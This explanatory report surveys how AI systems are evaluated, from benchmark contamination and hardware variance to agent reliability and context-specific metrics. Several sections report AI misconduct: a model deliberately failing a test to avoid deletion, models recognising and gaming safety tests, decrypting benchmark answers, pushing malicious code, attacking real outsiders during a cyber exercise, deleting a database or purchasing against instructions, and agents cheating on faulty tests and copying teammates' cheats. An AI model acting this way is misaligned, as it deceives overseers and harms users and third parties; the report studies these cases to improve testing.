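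*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks that leading tools tried to verify. One network, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, had 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. The team that proposed these transformers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification easier, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A tool earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one, which is sensible because a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

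For large models, NIST considers formal verification "not generally achievable". One reason is the number of possible inputs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier who can see only outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every allowed input. Another reason is that nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmful" or "a good summary", so there is no specification to verify the model against.

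Researchers can prove properties of part of a language system, but it is easy to read too much into these proofs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies safety filters, which classify text as harmful or harmless. Its proofs cover only the final classification step, not the much larger part of each filter that converts text into the numbers used in that step.

A compromise is to calculate limits on how often a model will give an acceptable response to one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this using the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. The software explores the most likely responses first and applies an automatic check to each finished one. Suppose the responses that pass have a total probability of 70%, those that fail have 12%, and the remaining 18% is unexplored. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 70% and 88%, so a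 company that requires 90% can already reject the model for that prompt.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the same budget, their method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling responses. Their method's guarantee is only as reliable as the automatic check, and it applies to one prompt at a time. To draw conclusions about other prompts, they have to test a sample and use statistics.

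### Models trained for one task

Assessors can get useful evidence about a model with one task, such as matching faces or predicting which patients will deteriorate, without a proof. They set aside some cases with known answers before training and use them only for the final test. Because the model was not trained on these cases, its error rate on them is a fair estimate of its error rate on new cases from the same population. NIST considers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, a relatively mature area of AI with well-established assessment methods.

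The estimate is too favourable if information about the answers leaks into the test. This can happen when the training and test data contain near copies, such as neighbouring video frames. It can also happen when the data include information that would not be available in time during real use. For example, a hospital might train a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from records that show whether a doctor ordered antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well on old records mostly by flagging cases that doctors had already suspected. Testing on held-back records does not reveal the problem, because they contain the same information. The assessor has to find out when each entry became available.

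Developers can also spoil a test by using it too often. Suppose they train 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and test them all on the same 1,000 cases. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the highest score will be about 92% by chance alone. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a version on one set of cases and measuring its accuracy on another.

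The results of even a clean test apply only to the population its cases came from. For example, a face-matching model might recognise 98% of adults and 85% of teenagers. In a test where 5% of the travellers are teenagers, it recognises 97.4% of people overall. At an airport terminal used by school groups, where 40% are teenagers, it recognises 92.8%. An assessor who knows the group rates and the new mix can calculate this without another test. If the terminal also has worse cameras, the group rates change, and the assessor needs new photographs to measure them.

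Populations also change over time, so a good result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. To check for this, *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the AI testing company Resaro, advises collecting real inputs that differ as much as possible from the original test data, writing correct answers for them, and testing the system again.

### Leaked questions and outgrown benchmarks

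The model inside the hospital tool can also write poems and fix code. No single population of cases represents everything people do with it, so its developers run many benchmarks, each standing in for some of those uses. In draft guidance described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asks assessors to record whether a benchmark measures what they want to know or only a proxy for it.

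Holding back test questions is harder for these models because developers train them on large parts of the public internet. The questions may already be there, along with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × accuracy on unseen questions.

If 30% of a test's questions leaked into a model's training data and the model answers all of those correctly, an overall score of 80% means it got only about 71% of the unseen questions right. Outside testers rarely know what share of the questions leaked, because they cannot search the training data. They can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. A large drop suggests that the model had memorised answers, although the new questions may be harder.

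A model with a search tool can also find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and software discussion pages. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Cutting off the internet would prevent this but make a test of web search impossible. Testers can instead block pages known to contain answers and read the record of what the model did. Similar problems arise in other tests. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models in a British test cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

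Benchmarks can also become too easy within months. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, who is more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, predicted that models would solve 32% of it by the end of 2026. Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that they reached 94% by September.

Assessors can learn little from differences between scores near the top of the scale. If 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably memorised some of the wrong answers. Two models can also do equally well on a benchmark and very differently on harder questions. A benchmark that has become too easy is still useful for other decisions, such as whether a smaller, cheaper model is good enough or whether an update has damaged one of a model's abilities.

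### Drawing out a model's abilities

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not draw it out. They may get a better result through elicitation, which can include giving the model clearer instructions, more computation for reasoning, suitable tools or repeated attempts.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase a model's score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its chance of solving a task at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Testers who make only one attempt per task cannot distinguish this model from one that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, which would still score 10% after ten attempts.

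The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how the system will be used. A programmer with reliable software tests can let a model try ten times and keep a version that passes. A doctor reading a summary normally sees one attempt and has no automatic way to pick the best of ten. For dangerous abilities, such as finding ways to break into computers, testers should try at least as hard as a determined criminal would, because a weak attempt that fails does not show that the ability is absent.

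A model may also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately got a failing score. The situation was contrived, so the experiment shows that sandbagging can happen but not how common it is in ordinary tests. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

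### Models that recognise tests

Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. This matters most for safety tests, because a model that behaves well only under test conditions can pass them all.

Anthropic measures this recognition in its own models with tools that examine their internal calculations, since a model can notice a test without writing that it has. cheema (2026) summarises the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator reviews a record of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence links test recognition to a choice the model made. Records count if they score 6 or more, and the share that did was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the newest of the four.

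These figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse when they recognised a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence from a small experiment with related models. The task offered an improper shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without this statement and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the share hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.

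Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level in a few months. Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise tests, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

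A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a good result. Suppose a model always behaves well in the share r of tests that it recognises. Then

misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test = misbehaviour observed overall ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If testers observe misbehaviour in 2% of runs, the rate in unrecognised runs is 4% when the model recognises half the tests and 20% when it recognises nine-tenths. If it recognises every test, testers observe no misbehaviour, whatever it does elsewhere. Real models don't always behave well when they recognise a test, so the true correction may be smaller.

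When a model can detect that it is being tested, a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. A model that takes an improper shortcut even after reading that it is in a benchmark will probably also take it in real use. An exception is a scenario so artificial that the model treats it as fiction, because writing a villain's lines in a story does not show that the model would act as the villain does.

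Progress can also be hard to interpret if models can recognize tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a British test in which the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project. Newer models behaved better in the same scenario, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they were better trained or recognized the test.

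More realistic tests help, because inconsistent data or implausible tool replies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Developers can also monitor their models outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this during training and internal use, in addition to running fixed tests.

### Testing the whole and testing the parts

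A company that builds a product on a language model usually adds other parts, such as instructions for how the model should behave, a retrieval component that finds relevant documents, and filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs. Several of these parts may come from other companies.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends first testing the whole application with all its safeguards in place, because that is what users will encounter. Testers then examine the parts, particularly if the overall results are poor. To test for data leaks, for example, they would first try to extract sensitive information from the application and then check its filters and instructions.

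Resaro used this order to test a Singapore Airlines assistant that answers travellers' questions from the airline's own documents. The test had 2,800 questions, about two-thirds of them fully synthetic. The rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. A language model broke each answer into claims, and a model judge compared them with the claims in a correct answer. Precision was the share of the assistant's claims that the correct answer supported, and recall was the share of the correct answer's claims that the assistant included.

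The airline can learn from these two figures whether travellers get accurate and complete answers, but not how to fix the bad ones. Resaro therefore also measured whether the search found the right documents and whether the answers stuck to those documents. Different combinations of these results point to different faults.

| Problem in the answers | Finding about the parts | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
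| Missing facts | The search did not find the documents containing them | Search |
| Missing facts | The search found the documents | The language model left facts out |
| Unsupported claims | The claims are not in the documents found | The language model invented them |
| Unsupported claims | The claims are in the documents found | The documents are irrelevant or wrong |

A product made from good parts can still be poor, partly because the parts' errors accumulate. If the search finds 90% of the facts a traveller needs and the language model includes 95% of the facts it receives, the answers contain only 85.5% of what the traveller needs. The traveller misses about one fact in seven, even though both suppliers can report a result of at least 90%.

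A product can also fail even when every part works as specified. Suppose a hospital's database correctly stores a dose as "250" in one column and "micrograms" in another. The connecting software passes on only the first column, as specified. The summarising model is specified to treat doses as milligrams, so it writes "250 mg". The summary gives a thousand times the correct dose, though all three parts would pass if tested separately.

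Engineers usually test conventional software by testing each unit and then testing how the units fit together. NIST warns that this approach often works less well for AI. A model's unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to work out how the model will affect the parts around it, and those parts may affect one another in several directions.

Tests of a whole system may hardly exercise some of its parts. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a filter is supposed to catch the harmful responses to the rest. A test with 1,000 harmful requests sends only ten harmful responses to the filter. A filter that catches just 85% of harmful responses would catch all ten about one time in five, so a perfect result is weak evidence that the filter is reliable. Testers can measure the filter much better by sending it thousands of harmful texts directly, provided the texts resemble what the model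 produces when it fails to refuse.

### Different scores from the same model

The software around a model affects its behaviour, so two testers can get different scores from the same parameters. One cause is the harness, which supplies the instructions, tools and repeated attempts. The sentence about a benchmark in peralice's experiment was a tiny change to the harness, but it cut Fable 5.2's rate of improper shortcuts by four-fifths.

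Differences in how computers do arithmetic can also change a score. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In bfloat16, a low-precision format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. The order can depend on the processor and on how many questions are processed together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token a model chooses, and the rest of a long chain of reasoning may then be different.

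Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* They set models to choose the likeliest next token every time, which should in theory always produce the same answer. But the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, varied by up to 9% with the type of processor, the number of processors and how many questions they handled at once. A two-point lead between models tested on different machines may therefore be due to the machines alone.

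Testers who want to compare models should keep the hardware, numerical precision and software the same, repeat the runs and report how much the scores vary. It is less clear whether they should also use the same harness, because a common harness removes one difference between the models but may suit one of them better. If each developer supplies its best harness, the results show what each model can achieve, but they also partly reflect the developers' skill and budgets. A buyer can avoid this choice by testing each model in the harness that the finished product will use.

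### What testers can do with different kinds of access

Much of the evidence described so far requires more than typing questions and reading answers. The main levels of access compare as follows.

| Access | What testers can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run benchmarks, search for failures and repeat questions | Detecting unspoken test recognition, or confirming which model answered |
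| Outputs and token probabilities | Also measure calibration from the probabilities and calculate limits as BEAVER does | Finding out what caused a response |
| The model's internal calculations | Also look for signs of test recognition and suppress them | Knowing exactly what an internal signal means |
| Downloadable weights | Do all of this on their own computers, and retrain the model | Controlling what other people do with their copies |

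Testers who see only a system's outputs may not know which model they are testing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a service that passes requests to several models could secretly substitute a cheaper one, and users could not reliably detect this from the answers. Anthropic is developing cryptographic proofs of which model produced a given response. Until such proofs are widely available, a hospital that buys access through another company should specify the exact model version in the contract and regularly repeat a small set of tests, which would at least catch large changes.

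Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers now need to see inside models, because models' ability to recognise tests increasingly affects what testers can learn from outputs. With such access, testers can suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this kind of analysis for Claude Mythos Preview. The analysis can provide evidence that asking more questions would not, but its value depends on identifying the right signals. If testers suppress only some of them, the model may still recognise the test.

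Outside testers have the most freedom when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. For example, if testers suspect that a model has an ability it doesn't show in tests, they can train it briefly on a few correct solutions and see whether its score on other tasks jumps. A jump suggests that the model already had the ability, because so little training would rarely be enough to create it.

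Criminals can use the same freedom to remove any filters the developer placed around the model, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A 99% refusal rate for the original version is therefore poor evidence of what people can do with a downloaded copy. Assessors should also test the model without its filters and after retraining it to comply. They should do this before the release, because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

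When a hospital downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers, nobody else can change or withdraw that model. The hospital can keep using the version it tested, and it can rerun the same tests on that version whenever it changes the instructions, the search or the filters.

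## What changes when a system acts on its own?

An agent's mistakes take effect while it works, often before anyone has checked them, whereas a mistake in a hospital summary does no harm until a doctor acts on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A grader who checked only that the purchase went through would have counted it as a success.

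### Assessing the steps as well as the result

Assessors therefore examine an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of actions it takes and results it gets from its tools. For a coding agent asked to fix bugs, they might measure the following:

| Aspect | Possible metric | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Share of bugs fixed | Tests run on the finished code |
| Side effects | Files changed that the task did not require | Snapshots of all files before and after |
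| Permissions | Share of runs with a forbidden action | A log of every action |
| Recovery | Share of runs that succeed after a tool fails | Runs in which assessors make a tool fail |
| Cost | Money spent per bug fixed | Bills for computing and staff time |
| Stopping | Time from a stop order to the last action | Stop orders sent in the middle of tasks |

Comparing snapshots of the files from before and after a run reveals whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether it read one. If a coding agent opens a list of salaries while looking for a bug, no files change, so an assessor can only find this out from the log.

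Recovering from errors matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any unrepaired error ruins the task, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks when it repairs none of its errors, 61% when it repairs half, and 90% when it repairs nine-tenths.

The agent that costs least per attempt may not cost least per success. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.67. If a programmer also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs per success rise to $12 and $7.22.

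Assessors should tell an agent to stop at several points in a task, because stopping partway through can cause damage. An agent that halts immediately while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither. Assessors should check what state the agent leaves its work in as well as how quickly it stops.

Raza and colleagues assess systems on eight dimensions, one of which, oversight, includes the ability to halt the system. If an agent waits for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight band is capped at 1 out of 4, whatever its other results. The rule is useful but lenient, because an agent could delete one database in ten without asking and still avoid the cap.

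### Success at least once and success every time

Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so assessors have to decide what to do with several attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, then

chance of succeeding at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of succeeding every time = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 70% of independent attempts at a task has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 6% chance of succeeding in all eight. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

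| Success on one attempt | At least once in eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 92% |

An agent that writes formal proofs should be assessed by whether at least one of its attempts succeeds. A proof checker rejects the failed attempts, which use only computing time, and an agent with a 70% success rate needs 1.4 attempts on average. A customer service agent gets one attempt per customer. If eight customers ask for the same refund, the company wants all eight to get the right answer, and a 90% chance of that requires a 98.7% success rate on single attempts. A failed attempt can also do harm that another attempt won't undo, such as sending a refund to the wrong account.

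Both formulas assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always solves the same seven tasks in ten would score 70% on both metrics, however many attempts it made. It could be more useful in customer service than one that fails unpredictably, because the company could learn which requests it fails and send those to staff.

### Whether reliability rises with ability

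Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times in a broader study of reliability. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
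| Predictability | Whether its confidence indicates when it will fail | Calibration, ranking of successes above failures, Brier score |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how serious the results are | Rule compliance, severity of harm |

For outcome consistency, they calculate p, the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 for a task that the agent always or never solves, and 0 for one that it solves half the time. With enough runs, an agent with a 70% chance on every task scores 0.16, while one that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the rest scores 1. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance on every task scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

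Consistency of resources is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean, averaged over resources such as money and time. If runs cost $2 on average with a standard deviation of $1, the score for money alone is 0.61. To measure fault recovery, the team made tools fail at random 20% of the time and divided the agent's accuracy with these failures by its normal accuracy, capping the score at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9.

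The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm results:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations.

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that causes one serious violation in 100 tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that causes four minor ones. A bank would not consider these agents equally safe, so assessors should also report the number of violations at each level. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

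The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

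Recent models were more reliable in some ways, judging their own chances of success better and breaking fewer rules. But they still often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most models coped well with failing tools, yet many did worse when the team merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

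The study gives good reason to measure reliability separately from ability, but it covers only two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could change the results. It used a model to classify which actions broke the rules. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have more capable successors, which may be more consistent.

An agent needs to be more reliable if no one checks its work before it takes effect. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 10% wrong, a reviewer who catches nine in ten errors reduces the number that take effect from 100 a day to 10. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it acts on its own.

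### Faulty agent benchmarks

Scores on agent benchmarks are often wrong, because these benchmarks are harder to build than lists of questions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the checker accepts a result only if the agent has solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. These flaws made estimates of performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

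An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some simulated customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the booking unchanged, but the checker also accepted an empty reply. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because it ran the code on too narrow a range of inputs. An earlier fault in the same benchmark left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them.

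Developers can catch some of these faults by running an agent that does nothing and another that tries to cheat. Both should score close to zero. When Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

Checkers also fail agents that have completed the task. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of agents that use websites and desktop software. Of these failures, 15.3% were wrong verdicts. The checker rejected a completed task in 10.7% of the failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One broken task was to find a computer's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be between 10% and 22%. The share in the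 sample varied by benchmark, from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on WebArena.

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their figures don't show how many recorded successes were false. An assessor therefore cannot simply raise every agent's score to compensate.

Broken benchmark tasks matter more as agents improve. If 4% of tasks are impossible, they account for 8% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but 40% of the failures of one that scores 90%. Developers who study the better agent's failures will spend much of their time on faults in the benchmark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a task that no agent ever solves as a warning that the task or its checker may be broken.

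Bad answer keys distort measures of reliability too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. On the full set, agents appeared more overconfident, since the benchmark sometimes marked a confident and correct agent as wrong.

### When the test itself can do harm

An agent with real tools can cause real damage during a test, and a badly designed task can increase the risk. In July 2026, the UK's AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure everything the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos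 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was avoided only because the people involved were vigilant.

The design of the test contributed to the agents going out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task while staying in scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks may push models towards forbidden methods, though agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the exercise had no real-time monitoring. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour.

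AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests, and was resuming most of the work. In its later account of the incident, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

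Telling an agent about a limit does not enforce it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected.

Asking the agent what it would do is not a reliable safeguard either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident at AISI with simulated tools. Six of the seven models tested often continued attacks that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people.

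Simulated tools make a test safer but can also make it less informative. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. It might have behaved differently on a real network, so the results are hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also describe real environments as simulated.

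Testers therefore need a realistic environment that restricts access to outside systems. They can put working copies of the software the task needs on a private network and allow only the outside connections that the task requires. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords and keys that soon expire, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. Before a dangerous test, testers can run a harmless program that tries to reach the internet, and measure how long it takes to shut everything down.

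Poor containment can also make the statistics invalid. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had intended to test the agents separately, but these runs were not independent, so formulas such as pᵏ would not apply to them.

### Why tests of one agent do not describe a group

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams, where each agent can see and build on the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests how this affects cheating, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code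 anyway or report the fault.

Among agents based on the same OpenAI model and working under the same rule, 7% of those working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Testing agents only one at a time can underestimate cheating in a team. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, an assessor would expect about one cheat in a team of 16. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If the automatic check accepts that cheat and the whole team sees it, about 14 of the other 15 agents will follow, at a rate of 94%.

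The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This does not show that it is safe in every team. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Small details of the team's setup also mattered. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

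Cheating spread among the agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record, 34% cheated themselves. An assessor who measured only the reviewer's accuracy would have missed this. The team's designers could remove rejected work from the record and repeat the test to see whether fewer agents cheat.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

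Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But cheating did not always persist, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show how easily cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in real companies.

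Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests. Such tests need many more agents, because agents that influence one another do not count as separate observations. Even 12 networks, with 3,072 agents in total, were too few to establish whether the pattern of connections affected cheating. In randomly connected networks, 34% of agents cheated, compared with 26% in networks of close-knit clusters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

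## How does the setting in which a system is used change the assessment?

When two organizations use the same language model for different purposes, the tests one needs may be of little use to the other. For example, a bank that uses the model to draft emails to clients needs to know whether the emails get the facts right and follow the rules on investment advice. An employer that uses it to screen job applicants needs to know whether it rejects women or members of ethnic minorities more often than other applicants.

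### What 17 organisations chose to measure

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, collected unusually detailed evidence on how organisations make these choices. It paired 17 organisations that had products based on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. The products came from ten industries. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outside users. Each organisation named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers looked for metrics for those risks.

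| Product | Priority risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool (MIND Interview) | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
| Airport assistant (Changi Airport) | Wrongful refusals | Share of refused requests that the assistant should have answered |
| Public health chatbot (Synapxe) | Unsafe content | Graded scale for how well it blocks requests outside its policy |
| Anti-money-laundering assistant (Tookitaki) | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates, names and critical instructions are present and correct |
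| Emails to wealthy clients (Standard Chartered) | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rates of invented and contradictory statements; similarity of drafts from the same input |
| Investment research assistant (Unique) | Inaccurate or irrelevant results | Mean reciprocal rank and other measures of its search |

An impact ratio is a group's pass rate on the hiring tool divided by the highest pass rate of any group. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool passes 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. It passes half of each sex and half of each race, so the impact ratios by sex and by race are both 1. But the ratio for white women compared with white men is only 0.67, which is why the testers also looked at sex and race together.

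The airport's metric, the share of refusals that are wrong, depends on the mix of requests in the test. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests, and the testers add 380 improper requests that it rightly refuses. Wrongful refusals then make up 5% of all refusals. If real travellers make only 5 improper requests for every 1,000 ordinary ones, the figure is 80%, although the assistant behaves the same way. Testers can avoid this confusion by also reporting the share of ordinary requests that the assistant refuses, which is 2% in both cases.

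The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in products meant for outside users. No public benchmark covers a company's internal documents, so the testers mostly wrote their own cases, simulated unusual ones or attacked the product. The testing firm AIDX, for example, designed attacks on a customer service chatbot in Malaysia around the country's religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or producing suitable test data.

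Even standard metrics needed adapting. "Faithfulness" can mean that a source supports every statement in a summary, or only that the source contradicts none of them. If a patient's reports don't mention allergies and the summary states that the patient has none, the summary is faithful only by the second definition. A common metric for summaries gives every fact equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary that leaves out the number of polyps may be useless even if the rest is complete.

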